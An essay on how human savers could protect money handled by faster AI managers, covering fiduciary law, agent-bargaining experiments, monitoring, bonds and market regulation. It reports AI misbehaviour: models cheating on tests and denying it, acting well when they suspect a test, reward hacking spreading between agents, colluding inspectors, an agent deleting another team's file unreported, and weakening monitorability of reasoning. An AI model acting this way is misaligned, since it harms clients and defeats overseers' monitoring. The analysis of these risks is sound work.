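Game theorists use a kind of proof called strategy-stealing. It shows, for example, that the second player in tic-tac-toe can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it herself, because an extra mark never hurts the player who made it.

AI researchers have applied a similar argument to the distant future. Suppose AIs that don't share human goals own 1 percent of all resources, and humans own the rest. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AIs. Each group could have its own AI carry out a plan as good as any that the AIs with other goals used to gain wealth. Each of the hundred equal players should end up with 1 percent on average, so humans would keep 99 percent.

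The bookkeeper's manager could therefore do whatever a clever rival would do with $400,000, and the profit would go to her account. The manager would only have to be clever enough to think of the same plan itself, without watching the rival and copying its trades, which would usually be too late.

One commenter expects humans to keep most of their capital, even if disloyal AIs are legal, as long as nobody uses violence and alignment has a "competitive" solution. Alignment is the problem of making an AI do what its owner wants, and a solution is competitive if loyal AIs are as cheap and capable as disloyal ones. The commenter was replying to a critic who compares human investors with landed aristocrats. The aristocrats had to deal with industrialists who worked for themselves. If the aristocrats had owned 80 percent of the capital, and 80 percent of industrialists and workers had been devoted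 to enriching them, they would probably have kept about 80 percent.

Much depends on how competitive a loyal manager is. If its annual return were one percentage point lower than a disloyal manager's, then after about 70 years its owner would have half as much as a rival who started with the same amount and used the disloyal one.

### Where copying fails

The researcher who set out the argument most fully lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the argument isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a good starting point. He worries most that people might learn to build clever AIs without learning to build loyal ones, in which case the bookkeeper could not hire the manager she needs.

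Several of the other failures could hurt her even if her manager were perfectly loyal. If the manager does whatever she wants, a rival could persuade her to give it bad instructions. She could protect herself by speaking to others only under carefully controlled conditions, but few people would accept such a life. Some ideas may also be easier to persuade people of, which gives an advantage to whoever benefits from those ideas.

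An investor who lives on her savings also has to spend some of them, so her manager can't copy a plan of never spending anything. The researcher imagines AIs that hold 1 percent of the world's resources and devote all of them to gaining influence, while humans devote only a tenth of theirs. The AIs might then end up with about 10 percent of the influence.

AIs might also cooperate better than humans. If they could state their goals exactly, they could agree on a compromise and run their money as one fund, while the 99 human groups quarreled. The researcher doesn't expect this to be a big problem, because he thinks humans have reasonably good ways to cooperate when they all want wealth they can use later for any purpose.

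He is less sure about threats. Copying works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain. Another critic of the argument uses a small game to show what can go wrong when both sides can lose. Two equally strong players, Ann and Bob, take turns. Ann values her own win at 3, Bob's win at 2 and ruin for both at 0. Bob values his own win at 3 and everything else at 0. Ann moves first and can surrender, pass the turn to Bob, or take a gamble that gives her a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruin for both.

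| Ann's choice | What happens | Worth to Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% she wins, 40% ruin | 1.8 |
| Pass | Bob gambles: 60% he wins, 40% ruin | 1.2 |
| Surrender | Bob wins | 2 |

Bob would gamble on his turn because gambling gives him a 60 percent chance of winning and passing gives him only 50 percent. Ann therefore surrenders at once, although she is as strong as he is and moves first. Property law would forbid the most frightening threats, but a price war or an expensive lawsuit can have the same structure. A retiree who can't afford to lose everything would often settle on bad terms, however good her manager was.

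Other readers of the argument found a problem with the word "loyal". A manager that uses only plans the bookkeeper understands can't match rivals whose plans no human could follow, but if it uses plans she can't follow, she has to trust that they serve her. The researcher replied that other AIs could help her judge whether a proposal did what she wanted, so she wouldn't need to follow the reasoning herself. But then she would have to trust those AIs.

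### What the law asks of a manager

Courts have dealt for centuries with people who manage property for owners who can't check their work. The law calls such a manager a fiduciary, a person or institution legally bound to act in the owner's interest. A fiduciary has two main duties. The first is loyalty, which means not profiting at the owner's expense or hiding a conflict of interest. The second is care, which means using the skill and attention that a prudent manager would use.

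Judges don't need to be clever to enforce part of the duty of loyalty. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took it for himself. The child may have lost nothing, since the child couldn't have had the lease anyway, but the court still made the trustee give up the lease and the profits. Under a strict rule like this, the judge only has to find out who ended up with the property, whereas the French judges in the Peronnet case would have had to decide whether a rent was fair.

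Such a rule could restrain a faster mind too, as long as someone could trace the property. If the manager sold the bookkeeper's shares to a company it owned through another company, a court might never make the connection. A breach would also be hard to prove if two managers did favors for each other's businesses and neither bought anything from its own client.

The duty of care is harder to enforce. Returns depend partly on luck, so courts mostly look at how a manager made a decision, using its records and the opinions of experts. A faster mind could produce a thousand pages of good reasons for any trade. Only other faster minds could serve as experts on those reasons, and the court would need some way to choose between them when they disagreed.

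Misconduct by human financial advisers is evidence of how well clients protect themselves when both sides think at the same speed. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms where many colleagues also had records. Misconduct was more common in places with many elderly people.

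Clients could have looked up these records for free. The researchers think many didn't, and that some firms specialized in serving customers who wouldn't check. The 7 percent also leaves out misconduct that nobody noticed, which is the kind the bookkeeper should worry about most.

A duty of loyalty doesn't protect clients from an adviser who sincerely believes in bad advice. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero examined the personal accounts of Canadian advisers and found that most invested their own money the same way they invested their clients'. They traded often, bought whatever had recently risen and chose expensive funds. Faster minds should make fewer such mistakes, so a client who hired an honest one could be better off than today's clients.

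Some researchers want to extend fiduciary duties to AI. In 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues proposed that AI systems that advise people should put the user's interests first, as lawyers and doctors must, and that their makers should disclose any conflict of interest. In 2023 John Nay tested whether language models could recognize a breach of fiduciary duty, using questions based on court opinions. The best model answered about 78 percent correctly, compared with about 27 percent for a 2020 model. Today's models would probably do much better. But an AI manager that understands its duty perfectly may still ignore it, and that understanding would help it hide a breach.

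### Bargaining through unequal agents

A loyal agent isn't enough if the other side's agent negotiates better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer's agent to get the lowest price it could within a budget, and the seller's agent to earn as much as possible. They tried nine models in both roles, with five budgets and up to 30 rounds of offers.

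To measure how much a weaker agent cost its owner, researchers compared each pairing with a negotiation between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7 to 14 percent less. At those rates, a retiree selling a $300,000 house through a weak agent would lose $21,000 to $42,000, compared with $3,000 to $6,000 if she used one to buy a house at the same price.

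The agents also made mistakes that no rival forced on them. Some told the seller their budget, although their instructions said to avoid it, and the seller then asked for that amount. When the budget was 20 percent above the retail price, several models paid more than retail. Even those that didn't overpay bargained less hard when they had more to spend. An agent that knew the bookkeeper had $400,000 might therefore get her worse deals than one that thought she had $1,000.

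Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. The employees told an AI what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded for them without asking for approval. The company ran four versions of the market with the same people. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Goods changed hands in only one of the all-Opus versions, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

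For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38.

| Who had the weaker agent | Zhu and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Paid 1–2% more | Paid about 12% more |
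| Seller | Received 7–14% less | Received about 13% less |

People with Haiku agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Anthropic also asked the twenty-eight people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other to rank their two results. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's. If they had all chosen at random, at least seventeen would have picked Opus about one time in six. People who told their agents to bargain hard got no clear advantage from it.

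The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they had little reason to look closely. The bookkeeper would pay more attention to the sale of a house, but she would see only one result and couldn't compare it with what a better agent would have got.

Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best, and the gap between the two Claude models was much smaller than the gap between a human and a faster mind. Still, the experiments suggest that unequal agents matter most when goods have no published price. Weak buyers lost far more on goods like second-hand bicycles than on products with a known retail price. Shares in a large company have a market price that changes every second, so a mediocre agent could sell them almost as well as a brilliant one. The bookkeeper would need a first-rate agent mainly for houses, private companies, insurance and anything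 else whose price the two sides negotiate.

A saver's agent would also have to be as good as the other side's. Fast minds cost more to run, but a firm that deals with a million savers can spread the cost of one excellent negotiator over all of them. Savers could also split the cost by sharing a manager, but they would then all depend on that one manager.

### Asking the manager, or reading its thoughts

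The bookkeeper could ask her manager whether it had ever cheated her, but it might not answer truthfully. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a trial in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when the testers asked.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI can read it for signs of a bad plan. Clients have no comparable view of a human manager's thinking. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and lists financial services among the high-stakes settings where this matters.

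AI models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening in models that AISI tested before release, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what the written reasoning shows. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers found, using measures they call imperfect, that models which are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning silently. They expect more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

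She could also set a trap, for example by having someone pose as a confused client with money to lose. But UK AISI found that one pre-release model considered whether its alignment might be being tested in 96 percent of cases. A manager that suspected a trap could behave well during the test and cheat its real clients afterwards. Traps would still help if the manager couldn't tell them from real business, because it would then have to treat every confused client as a possible inspector.

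Losing the ability to monitor AI would weaken the courts too. To decide whether a manager sold a client's shares for her benefit or its own, a judge needs evidence of the manager's reasons. That evidence might be a human manager's email to a friend or an AI's written reasoning. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They point to last summer, when OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the systems of OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in *Loss of Oversight* that such incidents may become harder to investigate.

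### Comparing results with an index

Even if the manager's reasoning is hidden, the bookkeeper can compare its results with an index fund's. If it keeps falling behind, she can dismiss it without knowing why.

The trouble is that honest managers fall behind too. Suppose a manager takes a fraction a of her savings each year, and luck moves its results above or below the index by a typical amount s, the standard deviation. Over T years, luck averages out to about s/√T a year. The theft stands out clearly once it is twice that size, which takes

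T = (2s/a)² years.

An honest manager would look this bad by chance about one time in forty. By then the thief has taken roughly a × T, or 4s²/a, so small thefts can cost her more than large ones before she has good evidence of them.

| Taken each year | Typical effect of luck | Years until it stands out | Savings lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4 | 19% |
| 1% | 5% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1 | 1% |
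| 0.2% | 0.5% | 25 | 5% |

In a faster economy, an investor would detect theft sooner but lose just as much before she did. If markets went through 200 ordinary years of news in one human year, and the manager stole 200 times as fast, the second theft in the table would stand out after six months instead of a century. She would still have lost 63 percent by then, and a yearly statement would arrive too late.

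The third row shows that the comparison works well if the manager has to stay close to the index. A manager with more freedom can defeat it. It might earn 3 percent more than the index and secretly keep 2 percent, and the bookkeeper would still see her savings beat the index by 1 percent. It could also take risks that rarely show. Suppose it sells insurance against a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year and would wipe out her savings. At a fair price, the insurance brings in about 5.3 percent a year. There is a 60 percent chance of no disaster in ten years, and in that case the manager beats the index every year and appears to be highly skilled.

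In 2010 the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that it is very hard to write a pay contract that rewards skilled managers without also rewarding imitators who simply bet that a rare disaster won't happen. Holding back bonuses for several years doesn't solve the problem, because an imitator may be lucky for that long. A faster mind would have many rare disasters to bet against, including some that no human had thought of.

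### Giving the manager less freedom

A narrow mandate removes most of these tricks. The bookkeeper could allow her manager to hold only an index fund, sell no more than $1,670 of it a month, and send the money only to her own bank account. The manager would then sell about $20,000 a year at most, and could steal only a small part of that through bad prices.

A mandate protects a saver better if the manager isn't the only one enforcing it. Zhu and colleagues told their buying agents never to go over budget, but one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over in almost 12 percent of cases. Most of the stronger models did so in less than 3 percent, which is still far too often for someone whose whole savings are at stake. If a separate company holds the bookkeeper's assets and refuses any payment outside the mandate, a disobedient manager would also have to deceive or corrupt that company to misuse her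 money.

A manager can also do damage while following its instructions exactly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared computer store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. A money manager told to raise $50,000 by Friday might likewise cancel the bookkeeper's health insurance for the refund. A longer list of forbidden actions would help, but a faster mind could search it for gaps much faster than a human could close them.

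The larger drawback is that a manager confined to an index can't copy what clever rivals do, such as buying into private companies before they list or responding to an unusual one-hour offer. The bookkeeper gives up most of the benefit of a brilliant manager when she makes it safe. She could compromise by keeping $360,000 under a narrow mandate and giving a bolder manager $40,000. If the bolder manager stole all the money it held, she would lose a tenth of her savings. If it increased that money tenfold while the index stayed flat, she would have $760,000.

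### Setting one manager to watch another

An investor could pay a second fast mind to inspect the first. The inspector might not need to be as clever as the manager, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The hidden clusters in rigged loan portfolios are an exception.

The manager and the inspector might also share the proceeds. If the manager steals $40,000 and offers the inspector half to keep quiet, a $5,000 reward for reporting the theft won't be enough. The investor would have to offer more than $20,000, and the inspector would have to believe the investor would pay.

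AI agents can learn to cheat from one another even without a bribe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass an automatic check, and some cheated to pass it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing the check accept a teammate's cheat. The figure was 4 percent for agents that had seen only honest work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

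Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new task, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An inspector that regularly reads a dishonest manager's accounts is in a similar position to those neighbors.

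But the results varied by model. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the faulty check in all 84 trials where it had seen an accepted cheat, and that warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in the large networks.

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, software engineer Mawer (2026) reports a different result from a small experiment. Mawer planted an approved cheat in some program code and had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, work on the code 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat or removed it. This is reassuring for an AI that works as a manager, but less reassuring for one that works as an inspector, because an inspector is useful only if it acts on what it finds.

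The bookkeeper would do best to choose an inspector from a different developer, keep it from seeing how other inspectors behaved, and pay it for what it reported. Her choice of model could matter even more. This week the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The rates differ enormously between models.

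| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Two models from the same company cheat at very different rates, so a developer's name is a poor guide. A saver could avoid the worst models by checking the table, just as Americans can look up an adviser's record, but the study of human advisers suggests that many wouldn't. Even at the best rate, 0.8 percent, a model that carried out 1,000 tasks for her in a year would cheat eight times. The true number could be much higher or lower, because the scenarios weren't about managing savings. Most of the cheats might be harmless shortcuts, but one could be selling her shares to a friend.

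### Making the manager post a bond

The bookkeeper could also require a deposit that the manager would forfeit if it cheated. Suppose the manager could steal $40,000, and she would catch it one time in ten. If caught, it would have to return the money and give up the deposit. Before counting the deposit, stealing would gain the manager an average of $36,000, or 90 percent of $40,000, so the deposit would have to be above $360,000 for stealing to lose money on average. If she caught only one theft in a hundred, the deposit would have to be almost $4 million.

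The same deposit can't protect many clients at once. A manager that put up $360,000 in total and stole $40,000 from each of a thousand people would take $40 million. Each client therefore needs a separate deposit, and the clients pay for it. If tying up $360,000 cost the manager 1 percent a year, it would have to charge the bookkeeper $3,600 a year, about 0.9 percent of her savings.

Someone also has to decide when the manager has cheated. If a court took the deposit whenever results fell as far below the index as in the earlier calculation, an honest manager would lose it about one time in forty. On a $360,000 deposit, the expected loss is $9,000 per test, and the manager would either add that to its fees or refuse to work for her. If the court demanded stronger proof, a careful thief would rarely lose the deposit. Deposits work best for breaches that anyone can recognize, such as a payment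 to the wrong account.

A good reputation can serve as a deposit too, because a manager that expects years of fees has something to lose. But a firm could run a faster mind for one afternoon and then delete it, so that mind would have no future fees to protect. The firm itself would have to face the penalty, and someone else would have to hold its money before the work began.

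## What could regulators and market rules protect?

Confiscating a dishonest manager's deposit works only if someone can tell that the manager cheated, and regulators often face the same difficulty. Some protections avoid this problem. An exchange can change how it matches orders without judging anyone's conduct, and an insurer can replace missing shares without knowing how a thief took them. But a rule against unsuitable advice works only if a supervisor can recognize such advice, which is hard when the adviser is cleverer than the supervisor.

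### Auctions in place of races

Speed races like the ones in London happen because most exchanges handle orders one at a time. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argued that this design makes firms spend money on speed that nobody else needs. They compared two products that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. A gap between the two prices typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the average profit from each gap hardly changed.

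They proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, keep them secret, and let traders withdraw them. It would then add up how many shares people wanted to buy and sell at each price, find a price at which the two amounts matched, and make every trade at that price. Orders that arrived early in the interval would have no advantage.

Suppose the bookkeeper has left an order to sell 100 shares at $100 or more. News makes the shares worth $101, and three fast firms notice. On today's exchanges, the fastest would buy her shares at $100 each and make a $100 profit. In a batch auction, all three firms' orders arrive in time to be considered together, so the firms have to outbid one another. Say they offer $100.60, $100.90 and $100.95 a share for 100 shares each.

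| Price | Shares wanted | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 100 |
| $100.70 | 200 | 100 |
| $100.92 | 100 | 100 |
| $101.00 | 0 | 100 |

At $100.92 the amounts match, and the bookkeeper gets $92 more than before, even if she missed the news. A market maker would do even better, because it would usually have time to withdraw its order. A firm 5 millionths of a second faster could beat it only if the news came in the last 5 millionths of a second before the auction stopped accepting changes. With an auction every tenth of a second, that would happen about one time in 20,000.

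The bookkeeper gets a good price only if at least two firms understand the news in time. A firm alone in the auction could offer $100 and keep the whole gain. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) found that a firm is more likely to be alone when auctions are more frequent. This could be a serious problem with complicated news. A court ruling that takes a human two hours to analyze would take a mind 1,000 times faster about seven seconds. The exchange would hold 70 auctions in that time, and the first mind to finish reading might be alone in several of them. An auction every minute would let its rivals catch up, but everyone would have to wait up to a minute to trade.

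Batch auctions don't stop traders from profiting from better knowledge. A trader who expects a drug trial to fail next week can sell in any auction before then. In the late 1990s, Taiwan's exchange matched orders only once or twice every 90 seconds, but individual investors there still lost a lot of money to fees and to professionals with better judgment.

Exchanges have little reason to adopt batch auctions voluntarily. According to a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make their money from data and speed, not trading fees. Batch auctions would make that speed much less valuable, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

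### Speed bumps, halts and minimum waits

A speed bump delays orders on their way into the exchange. If it delays everyone equally, the fastest firm still arrives first, so it helps only if something can skip the delay. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. It adjusts certain standing orders to the latest market price without that delay, so a fast firm's order often arrives too late to trade at the old price. Edwin Hu, an economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's main market regulator, studied what happened when IEX became a full exchange in 2016 and found no harm to the wider market and some improvement in trading costs.

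A Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, had a worse result. In 2015 it began delaying most orders by one to three thousandths of a second, but exempted a type of order that market makers use. Researchers found that market makers used the head start to withdraw their offers when a large trade was coming, and that costs rose for other traders across the Canadian market. Regulators therefore need to look closely at who can skip the delay.

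Trading halts stop all trading for a time. When American share prices collapsed on May 6, 2010, the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused its main share-index contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The borrower in the earlier example lost $80,000 because her lender sold during a false price fall. A similar halt could have prevented that loss if the lender had also had to wait.

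Halts can also cause the panic they are supposed to stop. In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closing the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, as investors apparently rushed to sell before they lost the chance. Regulators then dropped the rule. Faster minds would be better at selling before a halt, leaving slow owners to sell afterwards.

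Halts in single shares have caused trouble for index investors too. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Some exchange-traded funds, which savers buy and sell like shares, briefly fell 20 percent or more, although their holdings fell much less. Market makers couldn't work out what the funds were worth because so many shares were halted. The bookkeeper would have lost money only if she had sold that morning.

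In *What Do We Know About High-Frequency Trading?* (2013), the economist Charles Jones supported well-designed halts and "kill switches" that shut off a faulty trading program. In 2012, faulty software had cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in 45 minutes. But Jones warned against making traders keep their orders open for a minimum time, because that would discourage them from posting any. Batch auctions might make some halts unnecessary. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, that these auctions would attract more standing orders, so small crashes should be less likely.

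A 15-minute halt feels like ten days to a typical em, so the em still has far more time to prepare than the bookkeeper. A minimum time to answer an offer would often help her more. American law already requires anyone who makes a public offer to buy a company's shares to keep it open for at least 20 business days. European law gives shareholders at least 14 days to use their right to buy new shares, which would rule out the one-hour offer that a human could sleep through. A court can enforce such a rule by checking the dates. But faster minds would find it a long delay, because 20 business days feel like about 77 years to a typical em, and the economy could almost double during the wait. Companies would have a strong reason to raise money without involving human shareholders.

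### Rules that depend on judgment

Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts and main risks. The bookkeeper benefits from these disclosures even if she never looks at them, because rival traders read them. With an annuity or a structured product, she has to read the disclosures herself.

People often make poor use of even simple disclosures. In an experiment published in 2010, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian asked university staff and students, including business students, to divide $10,000 among four funds that tracked the same index. Fees were almost the only difference that mattered, but most people didn't put all the money in the cheapest fund, even after seeing a sheet that compared the fees.

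Disclosure can also make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of the coins in a jar, but earned more if the guesses were too high. Advisers whose clients knew about this incentive suggested about $24 on average, compared with about $20 when the clients didn't know. The clients didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the difference.

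A regulator could ask for one number that a slow reader can use. American banks that sell structured products now usually state their own estimate of each product's value, so the bookkeeper can compare it with the price. But the bank chooses the model that produces the estimate. If the product contained a hidden cluster of bad loans, a supervisor might not be able to detect it either. Detailed disclosure would help more if an AI adviser could read it for her, but she would again need one she could trust.

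Suitability rules make sellers responsible for whether their recommendations suit the customer. Since 2020, an American broker that recommends an investment to an ordinary customer has had to act in that customer's best interest. A supervisor can easily see what is wrong with locking up an 80-year-old's last savings for ten years, but it is much harder to show that one of two plausible portfolios will cost the customer half a percentage point more each year. The duty also applies only when the broker makes a recommendation, so a firm that says it made none may escape it.

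Bans can work even if the regulator doesn't fully understand the product. In 2018 the European Union's markets regulator temporarily banned the sale of binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on a price, to ordinary savers. It also limited how much customers could borrow to trade a related product, after finding that between 74 and 89 percent of customer accounts lost money on it. The regulator mainly had to count the accounts that lost money, which it could do because the bets, unlike annuities, ended quickly.

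A designer can change a banned product just enough to fall outside the ban, and a faster mind could do this in an afternoon. The regulator could instead list what firms may sell to savers and ban everything else. New products would then have to wait for approval, and savers would miss some good ones. Current American policy leans away from this approach, at least for futures and prediction markets. The headline of Finance Magnates' *CFTC Chief Just Said "We Do Not Decide What You Should Trade"* quotes the agency's chair, Michael Selig.

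### How America responded to AI trading agents

These questions became practical in 2026, when American brokers began letting AI agents trade for ordinary customers. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Public began offering agentic trading on March 31, Robinhood on May 27 and Coinbase on June 11. SoFi followed later that month.

A Robinhood customer connects another company's AI agent to a separate account, and the agent can trade only with the money in that account. This limit works however clever the agent is. But according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), the agent can also see the balances, holdings and order history in the customer's other accounts. If it passed this information on, the other side of a deal would know how much the customer could afford to lose.

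Robinhood treats agents' decisions as the customer's own and doesn't supervise or audit the agents. The customer can choose to approve each trade or let the agent act alone. The company warns that an agent may misunderstand instructions and be hard to stop in real time, and says the customer takes all the risk.

Regulators had anticipated some of these problems. In January, FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokers, warned that agents might act beyond their intended authority (Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026). In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), the SEC's chair said that firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. He also said the SEC would not tell firms which models to use, because such rules would become outdated.

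On June 23, Foster, Sherman and other House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about the new agents (Foster and Sherman 2026). They asked when an agent's developer would have to register as an adviser, whether agents must act in the customer's best interest, and whether a broker's duties change when the customer brings their own AI. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once, and whether the SEC had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes. Those limits are the most promising of these measures for markets run by faster minds, because nobody has to understand an agent's reasoning to enforce them.

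The lawmakers wanted answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that there was no public reply by August 13 and no plan for a rule on trading agents in the SEC's July agenda. It adds that agencies often answer members of the minority party late or privately. More importantly, it argues that Atkins's principle doesn't settle who "deployed" an agent when a broker provides the account, another company provides the AI and the customer connects them.

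The rules against manipulation have a similar gap. American law defines spoofing as making an offer with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept. LexBlog notes that it is unclear whose intent counts when an autonomous agent decides to post and withdraw orders. The trading algorithms that learned to hold back without communicating would raise the same problem. A regulator could instead forbid a measurable pattern, such as repeatedly posting large orders and withdrawing them within a second. But honest market makers also withdraw orders quickly when news arrives, so a broad ban would widen the spread.

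Selig said in May that the CFTC might write rules on how exchanges and other firms it regulates use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

### What insurance pays for

Deposit insurance covers an American saver's bank deposits up to $250,000 at each bank if the bank fails. If a broker fails and customers' assets are missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) replaces up to $500,000 for each customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. The bookkeeper's $400,000 in shares and bonds would fit within the limit, but SIPC does not cover most of the losses she has reason to fear.

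| What happens | SIPC pays |
|---|---|
| Her broker fails and $100,000 of her shares are missing | $100,000 |
| Her shares fall in value by $100,000 | Nothing |
| Managers issue shares too cheaply and she loses $2,000 | Nothing |
| She pays a bank $5,600 a year in fees and markups | Nothing |
| A caller persuades her to send him $50,000 | Nothing |

Savers may misunderstand what SIPC protects. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA found firms making misleading claims about SIPC protection in advertisements for crypto assets.

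SIPC can pay for missing shares because it only has to compare the broker's records with what the broker holds. Even that can be difficult. When Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008, his customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. American courts based the customers' claims on the money they had put in minus what they had taken out. To insure the bookkeeper against bad bargains, someone would have to decide the fair price of everything she bought or sold. She could also cheat the insurer by selling a $100 share to a friend for $50 and claiming the difference.

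Banks and brokers pay for these schemes and pass much of the cost on to their customers. The money could run out if faster minds attacked a large broker. SIPC's fund has recently held roughly $5 billion, and SIPC can borrow another $2.5 billion from the Treasury. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took about $6.3 billion, more than the fund holds, though SIPC doesn't cover cryptocurrency exchanges.

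Insurance could cover more than it does in America. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers whom criminals trick into sending a payment within the UK. The sender's and the recipient's banks split the cost. Even if banks recovered the whole cost through fees, most savers would be better off paying a little each year than risking everything. Requiring refunds also gives banks a reason to stop fraud, and they can afford fast minds to help them do it. But the refunds don't cover someone who willingly pays $50,000 for a genuine product worth $20,000.

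### Slow rules and unequal lobbying

Regulators usually take much longer to write a rule than firms take to launch a product. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software, and it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Brokers introduced trading agents less than a year later, and several had them within four months. If a regulator gave the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, an em would have about 164 subjective years to look for ways around it.

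General rules last longer than detailed ones, because a duty to act in the customer's interest still applies when the product changes. But someone has to decide what the duty means in each new case. Detailed rules are easier to apply but also easier to evade. A regulator could ease this trade-off by setting simple limits in advance, such as how long an offer must stay open or how much an agent may trade in a day. Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how they are distributed, connected and governed. Gong expects agents to work under human supervision in the near term. Humans could not supervise every decision made by much faster agents, but they could still cap the size of each account.

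Regulators would need fast minds of their own to judge conduct in fast markets. In a March speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), Atkins recalled an SEC commissioner's complaint in the 1970s that the agency wasn't getting the full benefit of new data technology. The current uses of AI in finance listed in FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) include agents that look for manipulation and insider trading. Inabinet (2026) reports in *CFTC's Selig Credits AI Efficiency Amid Staffing Crunch* that the CFTC has cut its staff by roughly 25 percent since 2025 and that Selig expects AI to help with surveillance and investigations.

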